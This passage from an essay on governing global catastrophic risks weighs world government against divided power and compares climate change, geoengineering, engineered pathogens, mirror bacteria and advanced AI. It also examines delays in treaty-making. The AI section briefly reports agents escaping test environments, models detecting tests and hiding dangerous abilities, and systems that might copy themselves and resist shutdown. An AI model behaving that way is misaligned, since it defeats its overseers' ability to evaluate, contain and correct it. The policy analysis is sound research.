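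He supports his optimism with a failed prediction. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that human life might end within the century unless the world united under a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. No such government emerged, and the catastrophe did not happen. This is weak evidence that the danger was small, because even if the chance of catastrophe had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of reaching 2000 without one (0.99^49).

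Thierer's doubts about enforcement also count against his own remedy, because a government that secretly breaks a treaty is unlikely to follow a voluntary standard. His proposals would create less dangerous power than a global regulator would, but they would do less to restrain the states he distrusts most.

### A government with no rivals

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers the worst outcome of uniting the world, a totalitarian government that never ends. The main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long, which offers some comfort. In a 2005 preview of the chapter, published on the economics website Econlib, Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives.

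80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Caplan for several reasons why a world government might last longer. Its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare with their own. Better surveillance could expose opponents before they organised. If medicine greatly extended leaders' lives, the regime would also face fewer successions like those that changed the Soviet Union and China.

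The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. The American think tank supports globalisation, so one need not be a nationalist to accept its argument.

The two Germanies show how much a rival state can matter. Millions of East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall, and those who stayed could see on West German television how their neighbours lived. When the regime collapsed in 1989, a working state next door could provide East Germany with money, judges and civil servants. But a rival does not guarantee a regime's fall. North Korea's government has survived for decades beside a freer and much richer neighbour. There, divided power has only limited the damage, by keeping tens of millions of Koreans outside the regime's control.

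This objection uses the same distinction between local and global failure that advocates of stronger governance rely on. People can compare a bad national government with others, flee it or outlast it. If a world government went bad, it would control the courts and legislators, and there would be no outsiders to help or to show that another system worked better. Such a failure could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

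Caplan saw a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He quoted this figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork. He feared that exaggerated warnings of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government, and asked people who want countries to unite against such threats to consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat". But he added that he had never lost sleep over world totalitarianism, and that anyone his chapter frightened was taking him too seriously.

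In *Stable totalitarianism*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities. It points out that a regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then entrench itself, which involves several unlikely steps. An existing world government would make gaining control easier, however, because a would-be tyrant could take over one institution instead of conquering many countries.

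Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance pose enormous risks. If so, Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree about which danger is larger.

### The break-even point

In the earlier example of five states that each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a global disaster, divided power carries a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent. Now suppose that a world authority takes over. Let r be the yearly chance of a technological disaster under its control, and c the yearly chance that somebody captures it permanently. If the two risks are independent, the authority is safer only if

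1 − (1 − r)(1 − c) < 0.049.

If the authority cut the technological risk to 1 per cent, it would be safer than divided power as long as the chance of capture stayed below about 3.9 per cent a year. If it did not reduce the technological risk, any chance of capture would make it more dangerous than divided power.

Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent risk, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.005 per cent a year. His estimate allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so the risk would be higher once one existed. But even a hundred times that annual risk would be about 0.5 per cent a year, well under the limit of 3.9 per cent.

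That favours the authority only because the assumed technological risk is so high. If each of the five states had a yearly risk of one in 100,000, their combined yearly risk would be about 0.005 per cent. An authority with Caplan's unadjusted risk of capture would then offer no improvement, even if it prevented every technological disaster. People who think the technology is very dangerous can therefore accept Caplan's estimate and still want a world authority.

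Neither of the two risks being compared is known. No state has yet caused a disaster on this scale, but that record is little help in estimating a small risk. No world government has existed either. Historians could count how often dictators have taken over national governments, but many of those dictators later fell under pressure from abroad, which a world government would not face.

The formula also treats the two disasters as equally bad. If the authority again cuts the technological risk to 1 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of capture depends on how bad permanent capture would be compared with the technological disaster.

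| Permanent capture compared with the technological disaster | Highest acceptable chance of capture per year |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 7.8 per cent |
| Equally bad | 3.9 per cent |
| Ten times as bad | 0.39 per cent |

If the disaster were human extinction, many people would choose the top row, since people living under a tyranny can at least hope it will end. If it were a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and the survivors rebuilt, the bottom row might be closer. The case for a world authority is therefore stronger against threats of extinction than against disasters the world could recover from.

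The calculation leaves out two further risks. States might fight a war over whether to create the authority or who should run it, which would count against it. Divided power could also end in tyranny, because one of the five states might use its technology to conquer the others. The risk of capture should therefore count against the authority only to the extent that it exceeds the risk of tyranny under divided power.

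A captured authority might also handle other dangers differently. Caplan claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously, according to a 2008 review on the blog Bayesian Investor of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes his chapter.

### Safeguards against abuse

Supporters of a global body can try to reduce the risk of capture by giving it a narrow mandate, such as only inspecting laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Its officials would then have no authority over elections, newspapers or taxes, and a mistaken rule would affect fewer people. But the body could not act against a danger outside its mandate. Somebody would need the power to extend the mandate when a new technology appeared, and an ambitious leader could misuse that power. A narrow mandate also works better for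 pathogens than for computing, because hospitals, banks and newspapers all depend on computers.

Separating powers makes capture harder. One body could inspect, another could judge breaches, and national governments could carry out the penalties, so a would-be tyrant would have to control all of them. As with the seals on *Challenger*, this works only if the parts do not fail for the same reason, and a single powerful state might be able to pressure all of them. Separation also slows decisions. If a dangerous design spread online within hours, a body that had to wait for a court and several governments might act too late.

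An expiry clause would end the authority's powers after a fixed period unless states renewed them. This would help end an institution that has become outdated or unpopular but survives through inertia. It would not stop rulers who ignored the clause, unless somebody outside the institution could force them out. The approach of expiry would also be dangerous, because any state whose consent was needed for renewal could demand concessions, and others might prepare to resume banned work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

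A right of exit partly answers the worry that nobody could escape a world government. A state that leaves can offer refuge to people from elsewhere and show whether different rules work better. But the states most likely to leave may be those that most need restraint. Thierer notes that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. States could require a departing member to give up the dangerous technology first, but then somebody would need the power to make it comply.

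A global body could instead only inspect and report, leaving each government to decide what to do. Because the body would have no police or army, a would-be tyrant would gain very little by capturing it. Governments could also try different rules. However, inspectors can discover a danger without being able to stop it. In early 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium had gone missing from a site in Libya, and inspectors reportedly found traces of near-weapons-grade material in Iran.

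Governments may then act alone. The United States and Israel were probably behind Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, though neither has admitted it. Thierer is unsure how much it delayed Iran and warns that such attacks could lead to wider conflict. Inspection without central command therefore suits dangers that develop slowly enough for governments to agree on a response, but it offers less protection if one laboratory could cause a global disaster within days.

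Most of these safeguards depend on states keeping enough power, including their armed forces, to resist the authority if it ignored its limits. But a state strong enough to do that could also refuse an inspection or continue a forbidden project. Disarming every state would prevent such defiance, but it would also leave nobody able to remove the authority if it became a tyranny.

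## Which technologies let one country's failure harm everyone

How much international authority over states is needed depends on whether one careless state can harm the whole world. The three views tend to start from different kinds of problem. Gradualists reason from the ozone layer, which many countries damaged slowly. Bostrom reasons from weapons that one small group could use to devastate civilisation. Lerner often reasons from problems that one country could solve for everyone, such as finding a cure or a way to deflect an asteroid. Each view is most convincing about its own kind of problem, so much of the disagreement is about which kind a given technology poses.

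### Three kinds of problem

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that a community's safety is not always the sum of its members' efforts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the idea with city walls. The city's safety may depend on the total of the builders' efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

| Problem | Safety depends on | City wall | Global example |
|---|---|---|---|
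| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Every builder's work strengthens one wall | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | Attackers climb over the lowest stretch | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | The largest x | There are several walls, and only the highest matters | Inventing a vaccine |

The global examples come from the economist Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). As long as smallpox survived in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating. In 1967 it still killed at least 1.5 million people a year. Eradicating it took about ten years and $100 million of outside help. The campaign nearly failed, even though eradication has by one estimate saved the world $1.35 billion a year.

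By contrast, an American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, mainly to protect Americans, and doctors now use them around the world. Cutting greenhouse gases takes more countries than developing a vaccine, but not all of them. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a significant difference.

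Hirshleifer expected people to shirk least in weakest-link problems, because a builder whose own stretch is low gets no protection from his neighbour's high one. He expected the most shirking in best-shot problems. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed both predictions.

A government that neglects its laboratories endangers its own people too, so it has some reason to keep them safe. In Varian's model, builders of a city wall who have the same costs and the same stake in the city could build as good a wall as a planner would choose. But when builders differ, the one with the least to gain relative to his costs sets the height of the lowest stretch. Adding builders then makes the city safer if safety depends on their combined effort, but less safe if it depends on the lowest stretch, because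 a newcomer may care less than anyone already there. Varian's remedy is a negligence rule of the kind Shavell studied, but no court could apply one to nearly 200 states that differ enormously in what they would gain from safety.

### Five careless states

In the earlier calculation, every state had the same risk. Suppose instead that 190 states each have a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a failure that harms everyone, and the other five each have a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 1 − (0.9999^190 × 0.95^5), or about 24 per cent.

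| Change | Yearly chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| None | 24 per cent |
| The 190 careful states remove their own risk entirely | 23 per cent |
| All 195 states move to a risk of 0.05 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Four of the five careless states match the 190 | 6.8 per cent |
| All five match the 190 | 1.9 per cent |

The careful states can do almost nothing more for the world by improving their own rules. In the third row they relax those rules and become five times as dangerous, but the world is much safer because the careless states have accepted the same mediocre standard. Coverage can therefore matter more than average strictness. This supports the gradualists' preference for rules loose enough for reluctant states to sign, provided those states also obey them.

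Each state in the example adds its own chance of disaster, so a treaty that brings in most of the careless states is still worth having. The fourth row shows how this differs from a pure weakest-link problem, where only the worst state counts and reforming four of the five would achieve nothing.

### When one success is enough

A protective technology is more likely to be developed if many countries try independently. If five countries each try to develop a vaccine, and each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 3 per cent (0.5^5). A single world programme would need about a 97 per cent chance of success to do as well.

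Lerner's case for redundancy weakens if the vaccine efforts are not independent. Suppose each effort fails half the time, and one time in five they all fail together because they copied the same mistaken design. The chance of having no vaccine is then about 21 per cent.

Vaccine research can also pose both kinds of problem at once. If each of the five laboratories has a 1 per cent yearly chance of letting the virus escape, using five laboratories instead of one cuts the chance of having no vaccine from 50 to 3 per cent but raises the yearly chance of an escape from 1 to 4.9 per cent. Governments may therefore want many teams designing vaccines but few handling the live virus.

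### Greenhouse gases

Whether one country's failure could harm everyone depends on how many jurisdictions could cause the harm, how fast it would spread, whether others could defend themselves, and whether anyone could undo it.

No jurisdiction's failure to limit greenhouse gases would be enough on its own to harm everyone. China, the largest emitter, produces roughly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and the harm builds up over decades. Other countries can partly protect themselves with sea walls and hardier crops, although poor countries may not be able to afford them. The damage is hard to undo because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

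A state that refuses to cut its emissions can do more harm than its current share of emissions suggests. Barrett explains that cuts raise costs for industry in the countries that make them, so some production moves to countries that make none. Even so, a single holdout only weakens the common effort. Climate change could become a global catastrophe through the failures of many governments, so an authority able to stop any single emitter would be poorly suited to preventing it.

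### Solar geoengineering by one state

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed particles that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C for a year or so. Solar geoengineering would do the same deliberately, for instance with high-altitude aircraft.

Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, estimates that cooling the planet through geoengineering would cost roughly a few billion dollars a year. He reasons that a determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody opposed it. That country might be desperate to save its harvests, while others feared damage to the ozone layer or changes to their own rainfall. Weitzman calls this a "free driver" problem, because the state that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Cooling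 is a best-shot problem for that state, while restraint is a weakest-link problem for states that want no geoengineering.

Far fewer states could keep a sunshade programme going against determined opposition than could pay for one. A sunshade needs topping up for as long as people want the cooling, and other governments could see the aircraft and threaten sanctions or force.

Opponents might also respond with counter-geoengineering, such as releasing a gas that warms the planet. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, find that this ability would stop one country from choosing the temperature alone. The two sides might cooperate or agree not to interfere with the climate, but they might also enter a contest in which one cools the planet while the other heats it.

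The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a sunshade is easier to remove than carbon dioxide. However, stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming if greenhouse gases had kept building up, and nobody could reverse the deaths from a failed monsoon. One state could therefore cause a global legal failure, though civilisation would probably recover.

Weitzman proposes that states vote on whether to use solar geoengineering. In his model, if an unwanted sunshade hurts an opponent three times as much as the lack of one hurts a supporter, deployment should require a three-quarters majority. Someone would still have to stop a state that lost the vote but deployed one anyway. Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that international law had largely or completely neglected solar geoengineering.

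### Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe that people have altered. Many countries have laboratories that can alter microbes, and some of the materials are for sale. According to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. A national law of this kind would help, but customers turned away by American suppliers might find a supplier in a country without screening.

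SARS, a natural virus, shows how fast such a failure could spread. When it broke out in China in late 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and once the virus crossed the border it spread around the world within weeks. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules of the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever. States have since revised the rules that left this gap. The World Health Organization's regulations bind all members by default, although a member can expressly reject them. This default suits a weakest-link problem better than a treaty that binds only the states that join.

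Other countries were able to defend themselves against SARS. Health workers stopped it in 2003, after about 8,000 known cases, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The same methods failed against COVID-19, partly because people could pass it on before they felt ill. Vaccines help in either case, and a country that develops one can protect everyone by sharing it, but a fast-spreading virus may reach most countries first.

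Barrett expects governments to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist attack and relatively more on limiting the damage. A country that prevents an attack receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and remains exposed to attacks that start elsewhere. But a vaccine stockpile protects the country's own citizens wherever the attack begins.

People can eradicate a disease only if doctors can detect it and interrupt its spread, immunity lasts, and no animal carries it. Health workers gave up trying to eradicate yellow fever after discovering that monkeys carried it. An engineered virus that became established in wild animals might likewise persist permanently. Whether civilisation recovered would depend mainly on how many people the virus killed before they had any protection.

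### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things mostly use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But no laboratory has made a mirror bacterium, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that most experts think doing so will take one to three decades.

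In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If the researchers are right, a single escape could harm people worldwide. The bacteria might spread more slowly than a respiratory virus, but they could persist in soil and water, where nobody could isolate them as health workers isolated SARS patients.

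Scientists disagree about how likely this is. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. They also did not know whether such an organism could compete for food outside a laboratory, or how quickly an immune system would respond to it. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes Ruslan Medzhitov, who helped write the warning, as saying that an escape could devastate the entire world. It also quotes a Dr Perrin, who thought the warning needed a deeper discussion of what the immune system can do and of the many drugs doctors might use.

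Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, so governments could set a limit before any laboratory does. One workshop participant suggested stopping short of a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Others noted that major technical hurdles may remain even after a mirror ribosome is built. A limit on the complete organism would give up little, since most of the known benefits come from individual mirror molecules.

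The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly said that nobody should ever create them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. None of these steps binds a state. Voluntary promises may work while only a few laboratories have the skill to make these organisms, but they will offer less protection as that skill spreads.

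### Two readings of advanced AI

AI is harder to classify because people disagree about what it can do as well as what governments should do about it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes three ways a failure in one country might reach others.

Misuse is the most familiar risk from AI. In 2025, criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If AI makes engineered pathogens easier to produce, an outbreak could start in more countries.

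A model can also spread beyond its developer's control. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that offers a model only as an online service can withdraw it or block a user, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can often remove the model's safeguards. One government's decision to allow publication therefore affects every other country.

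The third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues did not think the systems of early 2026 were capable of this, but they saw progress in the relevant abilities. Later that year, AI agents escaped from test environments, though people contained them. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

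In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did when factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals and banks likewise adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm or regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require a system to work reliably on minor tasks before they use it for important ones, so most failures should appear while they are still small.

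Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. A model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can filter out suspicious messages. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather prepare society to absorb failures and recover from them, an approach called resilience, than keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that if everyone depended on the same few models, a single flaw could affect everyone.

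The two readings share much of their evidence. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser on it. According to the report, leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, and people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. This does not necessarily contradict the gradual view, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a chatbot and relying on one for important work. Adoption is also very uneven, and probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

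Because adoption is gradual, a faulty medical AI would probably harm patients in a few hospitals before it reached every hospital in the world. Gradual adoption protects less against misuse, because a criminal does not need a regulator's approval or a reorganised factory. Resilience also depends on the type of attack. A software company can send out a security update in a day, though many customers will install it late, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Loss of control is the most uncertain of the three dangers. If an escaped system could copy itself and resist removal, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not contain it.

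AI therefore falls into several classes. Most of its failures so far have been local, or have spread across borders without preventing recovery. The risk that it helps cause a pandemic belongs with engineered pathogens. An AI system that permanently escaped control would pose a weakest-link problem, but nobody has shown that such a system is either close or impossible.

### Evidence that would change the classification

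For AI, it is useful to measure how long freely downloadable models take to match the dangerous abilities of the best restricted ones. If they took a few months, controlling a few companies would delay the spread of those abilities only briefly, and almost every jurisdiction could become a source of harm. An agreement among the leading states might be enough if the lag were many years.

Researchers could also compare novices who use AI for difficult laboratory work with novices who have only a search engine. If the AI users did no better, even with the newest models, the danger would still come mostly from trained specialists. In cybersecurity, it matters how long attackers need to exploit a new flaw compared with how long ordinary organisations take to repair it. Engineers could test whether escaped AI agents can be removed by trying to shut them down on an isolated network. Success would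 be reassuring only if the agents had really tried to keep running, which is hard to establish when models can detect that they are being tested.

Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or small laboratory-grown organs to harmless mirror components. A quick and effective immune response would make mirror bacteria look more like an ordinary infection, while a failure to respond would strengthen the case for a ban without anyone having to build the organism.

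Engineered pathogens would become less of a weakest-link problem if buildings everywhere had air cleaning good enough to stop most infections, or if every country could obtain a new vaccine within weeks. An escaped pathogen might then cause only a regional outbreak. Solar geoengineering would become a problem that only a few great powers could cause if sustaining it took a much larger fleet than the early cost estimates assumed. Greenhouse gases are the least likely to change class, because the world's total emissions would be the cause even if warming set off a sudden and irreversible change in the climate.

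| Technology | Jurisdictions that could cause the harm | How fast it spreads | Can others defend themselves? | Can people undo it? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | None alone | Decades | Partly, by adapting | Only very slowly | Total effort |
| Solar geoengineering | Many if unopposed, few if opposed | About a year | Partly, through pressure or counter-geoengineering | Mostly, by phasing it out | Weakest link for states that want none |
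| Engineered pathogens | Many | Weeks | Partly, and better once a vaccine exists | Sometimes, if no animal carries the disease | Weakest link for release, best shot for vaccines |
| Mirror-image bacteria | None yet, perhaps a few within decades | Unknown | Disputed | Probably not, once established in the wild | Weakest link, if the warnings are right |
| Advanced AI, if dangerous models spread or escape control | Few can build it, many could run copies | Possibly hours | Only if defences keep up | Not once copies are out of reach | Weakest link |
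| Advanced AI, if adoption is gradual and defences hold | Many, but each failure is limited | Months or years | Yes, mostly by ordinary means | Usually | Mostly local failures |

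## Whether warnings come in time for law to respond

Correcting the law step by step works only if smaller failures come before the large one and governments act on them soon enough. A warning event is a limited accident, attack or near miss that reveals a larger danger before the worst harm occurs. History is fairly good evidence of how long states take to act after such an event, but much poorer evidence of whether one will come at all.

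### From disaster to treaty

Each of the four disasters below led states to write new international law. The delays are in completed months from the accident or the first known case.

| Event | Law that followed | Adopted | Took effect | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, March 1967 | Right of coastal states to act against wrecks on the high seas | November 1969 (2 years 8 months) | May 1975 (8 years 1 month) | Did nothing to prevent accidents |
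| *Torrey Canyon* | Liability of shipowners for oil damage | November 1969 (2 years 8 months) | June 1975 (8 years 3 months) | Capped most payments and left out fuel spills from other ships |
| *Torrey Canyon* | MARPOL, on preventing pollution from ships | November 1973 (6 years 7 months) | October 1983 for its oil rules (16 years 6 months) | Relied mainly on the state where a ship is registered to enforce it |
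| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Duty to notify other states of nuclear accidents | September 1986 (5 months) | October 1986 (6 months) | Left reports of accidents with nuclear weapons optional |
| Chernobyl | Arrangements for help after a nuclear accident | September 1986 (5 months) | February 1987 (10 months) | Let each state decide whether to help |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | June 1994 (8 years 1 month) | October 1996 (10 years 5 months) | Set no penalties and covered only civil power plants on land |
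| SARS, November 2002 | Revised International Health Regulations | May 2005 (2 years 6 months) | June 2007 (4 years 6 months) | Set no penalty for reporting an outbreak late |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 (5 years 5 months) | Not in force by December 2026 (7 years) | Left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines unfinished |

For the seven laws in force, the median delay was just over eight years. In the earlier example of five states that each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 33 per cent over eight years and about 2.5 per cent over six months.

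The *Torrey Canyon* flew the Liberian flag and struck a rock outside British waters, and its oil reached beaches in England and France. The British air force bombed the wreck to burn the oil, although nobody was sure that Britain had the right to. It was also unclear who should pay. According to *Liability and compensation*, by the United Nations' International Maritime Organization, lawyers had well-established procedures for a collision between two ships but none for a spill that ruined the beaches of people with no connection to shipping.

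The 1969 liability convention made shipowners liable up to a cap, even when they were not at fault. Some delegates thought the cap was too low, so in 1971 states agreed to create an additional fund paid for by oil importers. IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)* explains that nobody could recover the cost of preventive measures that kept all the oil from escaping. States closed this gap with a 1992 protocol, which took effect 29 years after the spill.

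Rules to prevent spills took longer than rules to pay for them. States adopted MARPOL in 1973, but IMO's *MARPOL* reports that it had not taken effect when a series of tanker accidents occurred in 1976 and 1977. It took these accidents for states to complete their response to the earlier ones, through a protocol that absorbed the original treaty. A 1996 convention to extend the oil compensation scheme to chemicals and other hazardous cargo had not taken effect by 2009, because too few states had ratified it. IMO attributes this to practical problems, though the lack of a chemical spill as famous as the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill may also have mattered.

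After Chernobyl, states acted faster. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the explosion for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radiation could endanger another country. It took effect within weeks of its adoption because it needed the consent of only three states. It also requires almost nothing of a government until that government has an accident.

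The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run nuclear power stations, needed 22 ratifications and took ten years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* calls it an "incentive convention". Its 98 parties report on their own plants and review one another's reports, but nobody can punish a party for running a dangerous reactor.

Four disasters are too few to prove that states always adopt undemanding laws fastest, and the health regulations are a partial exception. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a revision in 1995 and finished it only after SARS. The revision then took just two years to come into effect, because the regulations bind members by default.

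### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, so if any warning could make states act quickly, it should have. States adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines.

No state can sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until its annex is finished, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). After that, 60 states must ratify it before it takes effect. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a deal, and that more are expected in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate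 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, the members repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, a year later than they had originally hoped.

The main dispute is about trust. Richer countries want to allow anonymous use of the genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit*. A company could then develop a vaccine without anyone knowing it had used the data, and the country that supplied the data might never receive a dose.

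*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes. This may be sensible for a poorer country, since the pathogens are most of what it has to bargain with. But if every government waits for better terms, the next pandemic could arrive before any of them signs.

Gradualists can point to a quicker response through the existing health regulations. States amended these in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, except for members that had rejected them, including the United States. International law therefore changed within six years of COVID-19, but the changes do not settle who would get the vaccines.

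### The disasters missing from the table

The table can include only disasters after which states could still write treaties, so it is no guide to how likely worse ones are.

It also omits disasters that led to no new treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The accident was a warning about laboratory safety and secret weapons programmes, yet the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

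Because the table starts with disasters, it also omits laws passed before any disaster happened. This third omission makes states look worse at planning ahead than they are, whereas the first two make them look better at learning. In 1967, for example, states banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had put one there. The treaty does not refute Chesterman's view that major institutional change needs a crisis, since it created no institution and asked states to give up something that few of them wanted. But it does show that some prohibitions are possible without a disaster, especially before anyone depends on the thing prohibited.

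### How survival and small accidents can mislead

People can also learn the wrong lesson from an accident, or from the lack of one. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, models a series of generations that each decide whether to use a risky technology. In a good world the technology is harmless. In a bad world every use has the same chance, λ, of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows which world they live in. If p is the probability that the world is bad, then after one use without a catastrophe it falls to

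p′ = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ).

Suppose p starts at 25 per cent and λ is 10 per cent. After ten safe uses, p is about 10 per cent, and after twenty it is about 4 per cent. This fall is justified because a harmless technology is more likely than a dangerous one to come through twenty uses without a disaster. But if the technology is in fact dangerous and people keep using it, a catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually. People will have the most reason to feel safe just before it happens, because p falls with each safe use.

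Whether the first generation should take the risk depends heavily on whether people can recover from a catastrophe. Suppose the generation that uses the technology gains 0.06, and everyone alive loses 1 in each period that a catastrophe lasts. Suppose also that people value each period at 90 per cent of the one before. Pitsuwan's formulas then give the highest value of p at which each decision-maker would go ahead.

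| Who decides | Catastrophe lasts one period | Catastrophe is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who counts every generation | 45 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Generations that count only their own lifetimes | 57 to 66 per cent | 29 to 33 per cent |

The figure for the generations is a range because each generation's choice depends on what it expects the next to do. When p is 25 per cent, the generations go ahead whether the damage is temporary or irreversible, but the planner goes ahead only if it is temporary. After 17 safe uses, p would have fallen below 6 per cent, so even the planner would continue. By then, however, people would have run a 21 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe.

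In the model, generations use the technology too little if the damage is temporary and people value the future highly enough, because most of the benefit of learning whether it is safe goes to later generations. The model also leaves out small accidents, so only a catastrophe can prove that the technology is unsafe. In practice, engineers often see a near miss first.

The designers of the Chernobyl reactor had more than one warning. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had a serious accident in 1975. In 1983, tests in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this, but they did not fix the fault or make sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it.

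A small accident may also differ in kind from the large one that follows. Isolating the sick stopped SARS but was not enough against COVID-19, so a government that prepared for another SARS would have missed people who spread the virus without symptoms. Even so, Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, responded to COVID-19 faster than most places, so an imperfect warning can still be useful.

Governments can also overreact to warnings. In 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. A legislature that acted on every warning would make many mistakes like this.

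### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every error in advance would make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that nobody can list all the dangers of a new technology beforehand, so people have to discover many of them by using it. If they try it in many places on a small scale, they can find errors while the damage is still small.

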